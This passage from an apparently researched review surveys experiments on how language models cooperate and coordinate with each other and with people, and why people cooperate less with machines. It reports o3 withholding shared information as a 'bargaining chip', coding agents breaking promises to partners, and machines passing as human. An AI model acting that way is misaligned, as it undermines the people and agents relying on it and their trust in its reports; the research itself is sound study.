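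A larger model was a better partner. With the plain prompt, the person earned 18.8 on average with the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter version, while the model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5. More reasoning made little difference to either player's payoff. A larger model can also retain more of what people have written, so these results don't establish that computation matters in training but not during play. The students had made their choices for a human partner, so the game can't show how they would have adapted to a model.

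### Learning from what a partner does

Repeated games give a model evidence about its partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If both go to the football, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both go to the ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different events, neither gets any points. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5 points per round.

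When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two events, it kept choosing its own favourite instead of taking turns, so the two matched in only half of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, while taking turns would have given each 85. Changing the wording, the labels and the payoffs made no difference.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was only observing the game, but it did not act on the pattern when it played. When they told it to predict its partner's move before each choice, it began to alternate from round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds.

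Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play with GPT-4, using either the ordinary version or the one that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the battle of the sexes game, people coordinated more often and scored more points with the version that predicted first. They were also more likely to think it was human.

An extra step of reasoning helped here, although longer reasoning had not helped with the Nottingham questions. One likely explanation is that GPT-4 could reason from several rounds of its partner's behaviour, while a player in a single matching game has none to draw on. The extra step also specifically directed the model's attention to its partner.

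GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached almost perfect coordination in a repeated battle of the sexes, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that results differed substantially when the instructions were in Arabic, English or Vietnamese, even though the payoffs were the same.

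### Conventions among models and conventions with people

Models can also develop a convention that none of them started with. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gained points if its partner chose the same one, and lost points otherwise. It could see only its own last five interactions and did not know it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15.

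Some letters won more often than others, even when single copies showed no preference in their first choice, and the favourites differed between models. In populations with only two letters, the researchers traced the bias to how copies responded to a mixed record of successes and failures. For example, a copy might keep one letter after a certain history but abandon the other after the equivalent history.

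Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training data and reproduced its outcome. In a *Reply* (2025), the original researchers say that the concern is important but does not rule out studying conventions that emerge through interaction. Whichever side is right, the experiment had no human players, so it shows only that models can settle on a convention with each other.

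*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) did include people. In each of 50 rounds, one player described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other had to pick it out from a grid of ten. The players took turns describing, and every figure came up once in each block of ten rounds. The table shows how often players picked the right figure.

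| Pair | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% |

People soon used short analogies, such as "the ice skater", and their average description shrank from 20 words to 6. Copies of GPT-5 listed shapes and positions instead, and still used 56 words at the end. When a person proposed a short name, GPT-5 often did not adopt it.

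In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became as short as those between people, and 59% of participants thought their partner was human. Accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs, although two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions understood each other very well. The researchers suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure, because a name like "leaping dancer" works only if both partners connect it with the same figure. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the experiment does not show whether more reasoning would have narrowed the gap.

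Groups of people and language models can reach agreement by adopting the models' vocabulary. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and models described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds with changing partners. Compared with human-only groups, the similarity of the final descriptions was 8% higher when an eighth of the members were models, 23% lower when a third were, and 14.5% lower when half were. When three-quarters were models, agreement recovered, but members described the shape with words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" instead of "rabbit" and "sit".

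A smaller model disrupted the groups less. When a third of the members were models, replacing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the similarity score from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 for groups with only people. A more capable model with its own stable way of describing things can therefore make it harder for a group to agree.

### Whose culture have the models learned?

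Language models predict everyday American social norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8% of participants. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated reading in church at 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7.

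Models are much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' predictions with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models predicted differences less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies would find a behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write less about how ordinary behaviour differs between cultures.

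When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to their predictions for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when asked in Arabic. The survey relied mostly on students, but asking one of the models about students barely improved its predictions. These prompts may also have failed to draw out some of what the models had learned, as happened with Saturday night.

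Language models hold some information about which cultures are similar. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how models represent 43 countries internally with how people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. People in countries that a model represented as similar tended to report similar values, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54. Geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey.

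A model that underestimates cultural differences could make the same mistake as the players in Jackson and Xing's experiment, who expected people in the other country to divide money as people in their own country did. Testing this would mean having the same model coordinate with people from several countries, and such tests are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Codenames Duet, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words it refers to. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that Shaikh and colleagues collected 794 games by 153 players and found that information about the players' social and cultural backgrounds improved predictions of their clues and guesses. A model that knew its partner's background might therefore choose better clues, if what it has learned about that background is accurate.

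## Does more reasoning make language models less cooperative?

A model that can predict how people usually behave may still not cooperate with them. In a social dilemma, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out could lead them to conclude that defecting brings a higher payoff. Rand, Greene and Nowak suggested that deliberation makes people less cooperative in a similar way. Later experiments found little evidence of this, but the idea has led researchers to run similar tests on language models.

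### Early evidence against reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) adapted the four-player public goods game from that research. Each player had 100 points and could either keep them all or contribute them all. Contributions were doubled and split equally among all four players, so a player always earned 50 points more by keeping the points.

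OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 one-round trials. Li and Shirado then made it write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Most of the drop in cooperation appeared by the fifth or sixth step, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

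They then compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials of each game with each model. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the public goods game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its Thinking version | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
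| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same model with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in the table that played with its reasoning mode both off and on, so the other pairs may differ in their training as well as their reasoning. With reasoning on, it still cooperated more than 90% of the time, but when it could give points away, it gave an average of 32 of its 100 points instead of 41.

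Li and Shirado also had groups play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals appear to count the whole group's gain from contributing, which could be at most 4 × 10 × 100 = 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then contributed less as the game went on, while o1 contributed more. Groups with two of each model began with 57.5% of players contributing and ended below 50%.

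Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the contributions grew by 60% before the players shared them. Players could also join a group whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Without rewards or punishments, a player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

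| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than any of the other models. But o3-mini, the only model tested at several reasoning settings, contributed more at higher settings, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This trend is uncertain because the high setting had only one run. The model's earnings fell as its contributions rose, probably because the players punished one another more.

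DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average in this game and never free-rode, although it usually kept its points in Li and Shirado's one-round game. A model's cooperation in one dilemma does not seem to reliably predict its cooperation in another.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning when they had a long record of past play. The effect of reasoning again depended on the game. It lowered the cooperation of Llama 3.3 70B most in a trust game, by 93 percentage points. In simpler games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the most capable models often cooperated every time with or without reasoning.

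### What were the models trying to achieve?

In a one-round dilemma, a player who cares only about their own points does best by defecting. A model that assumes its goal is to maximize its own points should therefore defect more often as its reasoning improves. Li and Shirado's prompt described what each player would earn and presented everything else, including trust and future interaction, as uncertain. It did not give the model a goal, but in one trial the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The instruction to reflect and respond again might also have suggested to the model that its first answer was wrong.

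Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left the goal out of their prompts. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that it is unclear what goals models have, and that models cannot receive the payments that motivate people in experiments. Perrault and Wilder found that changing the framing of a task, or the role given to the model, could change its behaviour dramatically.

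Reasoning can also be short-sighted. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the value of a single turn and defected, which lowered their payoffs. They cooperated more steadily with a generous partner when the researchers emphasised the long term.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested cooperation without a conflict of interest. Ten agents, all copies of one model, worked on tasks that each required pieces of information held by other agents. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. They instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested every piece it needed and fulfilled every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

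To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to share what they knew. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their work. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
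|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when it always got answers. Its main failing was withholding information. In about 39% of its private reasoning notes, o3 explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth as much as completing a task, nearly tripled its output.

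o3 seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation, even though it gained nothing directly by withholding, so selfishness can't fully explain these results. Reasoning doesn't explain the differences between models either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and did best. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, did worst, largely because it handled the tasks badly.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests when the agents made their own, but its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. The automated requests may have changed how it behaved, so the results from that condition are not a pure measure of willingness to help.

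Cooperation can also fail when agents withhold nothing from each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The two features were compatible, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code. They could message each other at any time and succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

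Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features and had the advantage of seeing both descriptions. Messages between the paired agents reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the success rate, and many were vague or arrived too late. Agents also broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner knew or planned. This was mainly a coordination problem, since neither agent benefited from spoiling the other's work.

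### Newer models and longer games

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2.

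Thinking ahead favours cooperation in such a game, because a partner who plays tit-for-tat punishes defection. But the partner can't punish a defection in the last round, so a player who thinks ahead and cares only about points should cooperate for 19 rounds and then defect, which earns 19 × 5 + 7 = 102 points instead of 100.

The partners in the experiment were scripted. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. The newer models cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time, compared with about 74% for the older models, and with extortionate partners 18% of the time. Overall cooperation did not fall between generations in either of the two families for which the paper gives figures, staying at about 57% for Claude and rising from 43% to 54% for OpenAI's model.

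The models differed most in the last round with a generous partner. Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and, if that was bad, on the partner's facial expressions.

de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations suggest that they were often trying to match their partner. The newer models cooperated in every round. An older model's cooperation in a dilemma may therefore have reflected a habit of matching or a misunderstanding of the payoffs, as well as any inclination to be kind.

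With one exception, the newer models still cooperated throughout the harmony game when the researchers reduced the models' thinking to a minimum. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from training or other differences between the generations. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, which they had not done in the main tests of the older models.

The largest comparison, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three pairs of models in the study help to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences.

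| Pair | Cooperation without thinking mode | Cooperation with thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Thinking mode made little difference to the first two models, and the DeepSeek reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its non-reasoning counterpart. Li and Shirado had found the opposite for the DeepSeek pair in one-round games, but Affonso's games mostly lasted ten rounds, so the models had more reason to look ahead. But models without a thinking mode could still write out some reasoning before they chose, which may have narrowed the gap.

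Differences between developers were much larger. Anthropic's four biggest models cooperated 69–72% of the time. Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over several generations of Google's Flash models, but fell from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's smallest models. Affonso attributes these differences mainly to training, but the data can't show which part of training is responsible. The comparison is also uneven, because the most advanced models played only scripted partners, while the cheaper ones also played each other.

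Models from different developers varied widely in their willingness to cooperate in a dilemma but far less in coordination games, where they succeeded 62–85% of the time. Affonso's results thus support treating the ability to coordinate and the willingness to cooperate as separate problems.

### An experiment that would isolate reasoning

de Melo and colleagues say that a better test would take one fixed model and change only how much it reasons, preferably over several levels. The lowest level would have to prevent the model from reasoning in its visible answer. The experiment should also state the model's goal and vary the length of the game, because two different explanations make the same prediction for the kind of game that Li and Shirado used.

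| Stated goal | Game | Prediction if reasoning itself makes models less willing to cooperate | Prediction if reasoning helps models pursue their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn points for yourself | One round | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Earn points for yourself | Many rounds with a partner who reciprocates | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
| Earn points for the group | One round | Less cooperation | More cooperation |

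Only the last two rows can distinguish between the explanations, and only if the model does not already cooperate almost every time. A harmony game would help detect simple mistakes. This experiment would measure only the effect of reasoning during play. To learn whether training a model to reason changes its inclinations, researchers would need to compare versions saved before and after that training.

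### Why results among models may not apply to people

None of these experiments paired a model with a live human player, and a model's choices depend heavily on its partner. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Two such models could keep defecting after a single defection, whereas a forgiving person could restore cooperation. Four copies of o1 may also have kept contributions low by responding to one another, since o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o.

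People can also talk to a model and propose a deal, which the models in these dilemma games could not do. GPT-5.2 took advantage of generous scripted partners in the last round, but it cooperated in the first round of nearly every game with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. In that experiment, nobody knew which round would be the last, so no player could plan to defect safely in it.

The models may have assumed that they were playing with people, because Li and Shirado's prompts called the other players "participants" and de Melo and colleagues' prompts described the partner as a participant from an online pool. If so, the models' choices could still show how they would treat a person at the start of a game, but not how the person would respond.

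Models that cooperate well with each other may not cooperate well with people. Two copies of GPT-5 understood each other's descriptions of abstract figures far better than a person and GPT-5 did. Khatua and colleagues suggest that working with people requires the same basic abilities as working with other agents, but they tested only pairs of agents. Pairing an agent with a human programmer could give different results, because the person might ask about a vague message before writing any code, or might trust a promise that the agent then fails to keep.

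## Do people cooperate less when they know the partner is a machine?

People might refuse to cooperate with a machine because it is a machine, even if it could predict their behavior perfectly and offered them fair deals. Where this machine penalty occurs, it comes from how people respond to machines, so more computing power would not by itself remove it.

### The same algorithm under two labels

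A machine may play differently from a person, so comparing how people treat the two does not isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, half with another person and half with Crandall's algorithm S++, which sends no messages. To isolate the effect, they told some participants in each half the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the others the opposite.

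People cooperated 46% of the time with the algorithm S++ and 41% of the time with other people. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But telling people they were playing with a bot reduced their cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. S++ had the same computing power whether or not people were told it was a bot, so computing power can't explain the drop.

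Whether the partner was labeled a bot or a human made no detectable difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. The gap lasted through the 50th round, so experience with a cooperative partner did not close it.

The algorithm's reactions may have widened the gap. People defected more when they knew it was a bot, so its aspiration (the payoff it treats as achievable) fell further, and it became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

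Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who did not get this advice.

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that labels also affected how much people cooperated with a language model. Thirty people played three games of 50 rounds, each time with GPT-4 Turbo, which was introduced once as a person, once as a program with fixed rules and once as a language model.

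### Trusting a machine but exploiting it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated these explanations by recording both what people in the United States did and what they expected their partner to do. The games were one-off, so nobody could retaliate or build a reputation. The AI cooperated at the same rate as people had in the same role.

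In the trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The table also covers three games in which both players choose at the same time.

| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
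|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Chance could explain all the differences in what people expected. The largest difference in behaviour was among second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. Suppose that guilt, or any other reluctance to exploit a partner, is worth *g* points to a second player. That player shares the money when

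70 > 100 − *g*, or *g* > 30.

By this measure, three-quarters of people had enough reluctance to spare a person, but only a third had enough to spare an AI.

People cooperated about as often with an AI as with a person when cooperation was in their own interest. In the trust game, a first player who expects the second to share earns more by cooperating, and so does a player in the stag hunt who expects the other to hunt the stag. This may also be why the label made no detectable difference in the first round of the repeated game, where cooperating at the start can increase later earnings. When people cooperated less with an AI in these games, it was therefore because they were less willing to cooperate, not because of what they predicted the partner would do.

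The review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon et al., 2024) reports that when people divided money with a partner who had no say, they gave 39% to a person but only 16% to a machine. Mistrust can't explain this difference, because the partner made no choice. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes such cases as reciprocity with unequal obligations, in which people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favour.

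### Why people feel free to exploit machines

People might cooperate less with a machine because they want to beat it. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the stag hunt game. A player who defected on a cooperating partner got 50 points instead of 100, but the partner got nothing, so a competitive player might have defected to come out ahead. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, however, 91% cooperated with an AI and 98% with a person. The researchers attributed the small gap to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

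Seeing machines as outsiders doesn't seem to explain the lower cooperation. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but here people expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that people decide by intuition when they play with a person and deliberate when they play with a machine.

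Differences in guilt fit the results better. A ninth experiment used a new game in which the partner had to take a risk that could benefit only the participant. Participants then chose whether to return the kindness or take everything. They returned it to a person 43% of the time and to an AI 22% of the time, and those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. Because participants reported their feelings after the game, the experiment doesn't show that feeling less guilt caused them to exploit the AI.

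People may feel little guilt about exploiting a machine because they think nobody loses. Bonnefon et al. cite a survey of 160 experiments in which 82% of the instructions did not explain what happened to the money machines earned. Karpus and his co-authors told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. An institution is not a particular person, though, and other researchers have found that people share more with a computer when its earnings determine what another human receives. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about who gets hurt rather than hostility to machines.

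Another possibility is that people see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves a return, but think a machine only does what its designers programmed it to do. The researchers suggested this explanation but did not test it.

### Japan and the United States

If the penalty depends on what people think they owe machines, it could vary with the norms they have learned. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, translated the instructions for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma into Japanese and compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier study.

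| | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a person | United States, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player shared in the trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese participants felt about as guilty about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person, whereas Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person.

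Karpus and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan. In the trust game, Japanese participants shared with an AI 10 percentage points less often than with a person. Chance could explain that gap, but the researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in the two games combined. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is stronger, though it comes mainly from the trust game, since the difference between the countries in the prisoner's dilemma was not statistically significant.

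The researchers used "culture" to mean only the country where people live, but Japan and the United States also differ in language and economic circumstances. They suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to believe that robots have feelings, to worry about their reputation even with a machine, or to think of a human who benefits from the machine. If norms explain the difference, culture can affect cooperation with a machine even when the machine has learned nothing about that culture.

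### Groups, rewards and punishments

Experiments with groups show that people don't always cooperate less when they know a partner is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each group had three people and a bot, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. Every player received 100 tokens a round, and contributions grew by half before the four players shared them.

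Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People contributed more after rounds in which the others contributed more. The label also had no detectable effect when participants later played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their group.

However, players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Some bots always contributed everything and others nothing, but this made no detectable difference to how much people gave. Holding back was also a poor way to exploit the bot, because it hurt the two other people in the group. Each token a player contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so withholding one took 0.375 tokens from the bot and 0.75 from the other two people combined.

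*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 2,000 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four. The researchers told some participants that their three partners were human and others that all three were machines, although every player was a person. In some groups, players could give up part of their earnings to reward or punish one another. The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines, with 95% confidence intervals.

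| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player contributed | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and give punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and give either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but players still gave less to supposed machines than to supposed humans unless they could use both. The gap may have narrowed partly because players cooperated less with supposed humans. Having both tools rather than one raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to supposed humans by 1 token, though the decrease could be due to chance.

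Makovi and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that people tested how little they could give a machine. When players could only reward each other, participants who received two or three rewards from partners they believed were machines tended to contribute less in the next round, while those who believed their partners were human kept their contributions steady. This difference disappeared when players could also punish each other, even though they used only 2–4% of their opportunities to do so. The researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

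They also told some groups that only one or two of the partners were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that thought everyone was human. This agrees with the result from Mutzner and colleagues, and suggests that people contribute less mainly when they think no other person is involved.

Repetition alone does not remove the penalty, since it lasted through 50 silent rounds with S++. Conversation might remove it, since Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty among people who could chat with GPT-5.2. But the experiments also differ in their payoffs, participants and kind of machine, and people had become more familiar with AI by 2026. An experiment with both human and machine partners that varied only whether the partners could talk would show how much conversation contributes.

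### Disclosure and norms

In the game with S++, telling people that their partner was a machine reduced cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept hidden machines in return for better results, much as orchestras have musicians audition out of sight. A machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because the question would reveal what it is, so people would have to agree beforehand on a general policy that allowed the deception. The researchers argue that, without such an agreement, hiding the machine would violate people's autonomy and dignity.

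Bonnefon et al. note that ethical codes for AI typically forbid machines to pass as humans. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by saying he hoped people would have "a right to know in most situations". Machines that pass as humans could also harm cooperation between people. Karpus and colleagues point out that someone who suspects that any anonymous partner might be a machine could start to exploit humans too.

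A designer could instead make an openly artificial partner seem more human, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In the studies that Bonnefon and his co-authors reviewed, giving robots eyes or emotional expressions had no significant effect on cooperation. In one study of 80 robot faces, people cooperated least with those about two-thirds of the way from mechanical to human. The few successful attempts gave robots feminine features, which exploits stereotypes about women. Research Outreach's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reports more promising results from Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada, who found that simple cultural and emotional cues reduced the bias against machines.

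Designers can encourage cooperation without disguising the machine. They can let it discuss plans, give it a way to respond to defection, and tell people who loses when they exploit it. Karpus and his co-authors warn that publicly promising that AI will cooperate unconditionally could invite exploitation. Oudah and her colleagues saw people take advantage of their more lenient algorithm.

These measures change people's incentives and information but do not settle what people owe to machines. Bonnefon et al. suggest developing new norms for machines instead of making them resemble people so that old norms apply. For example, a driver who refuses to let a self-driving car merge won't get an angry look from the car, but other road users could still come to see the refusal as rude, especially if the car is carrying passengers.

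## What does the evidence imply for designing AI partners?

An AI partner can fail with people in several ways, each needing a different remedy. It may not know which convention they follow, or may work out the right response too late. People may be unable to predict its next action. It may also do its own task well while weakening habits that people rely on when dealing with one another.

### Learning a convention while using it

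Designers can prepare an agent for human conventions by keeping its search close to human play, as in Diplomacy, or by training it with varied partners, as in Overcooked. The agent still has to learn how its current partner behaves.

Suppose that the partner follows one of two conventions, A or B, and the agent starts by thinking them equally likely. Whichever convention the partner follows, 90% of their actions fit it and 10% fit the other. By Bayes' rule,

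new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the action under A / probability of the action under B).

An action that fits A multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three such actions in a row raise even odds to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. If a fourth action fits B, the odds fall back to 81 to 1.

The agent learns quickly after the first meeting. If it always follows the more likely convention, it chooses wrongly 50% of the time at the first meeting, 10% at the second and third, and 2.8% at the fourth. However long the two keep meeting, it makes only about 0.8 mistakes in total on average, mostly at the first meeting.

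In Overcooked, such a mistake wastes a moment, but on a narrow road it could cause a crash. Suppose a mistake loses 100 points, while stopping to let the partner pass loses 1 point and still shows the agent what the partner does. Guessing at the first meeting would lose 50 points on average. After two consistent observations, following the more likely convention would still lose an average of 100/82, or 1.2 points. That is more than the 1 point lost by stopping, so the agent should stop again. After three, the average loss is only 0.14 points, and the agent should go ahead, having lost 3 points by stopping.

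This calculation assumes that the partner's convention is on the agent's list and stays the same. If the partner switches when the odds are 729 to 1, the agent must see three contrary actions to return to even odds. People also adapt to the agent, so both may change at once and fail to coordinate again.

An agent that has to relearn the whole task with each new partner will adapt slowly. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore divide the agent's neural network into one part for the task and another for each partner. The probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

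*g*task(*a* | *s*) × *g*partner(*a* | *z*),

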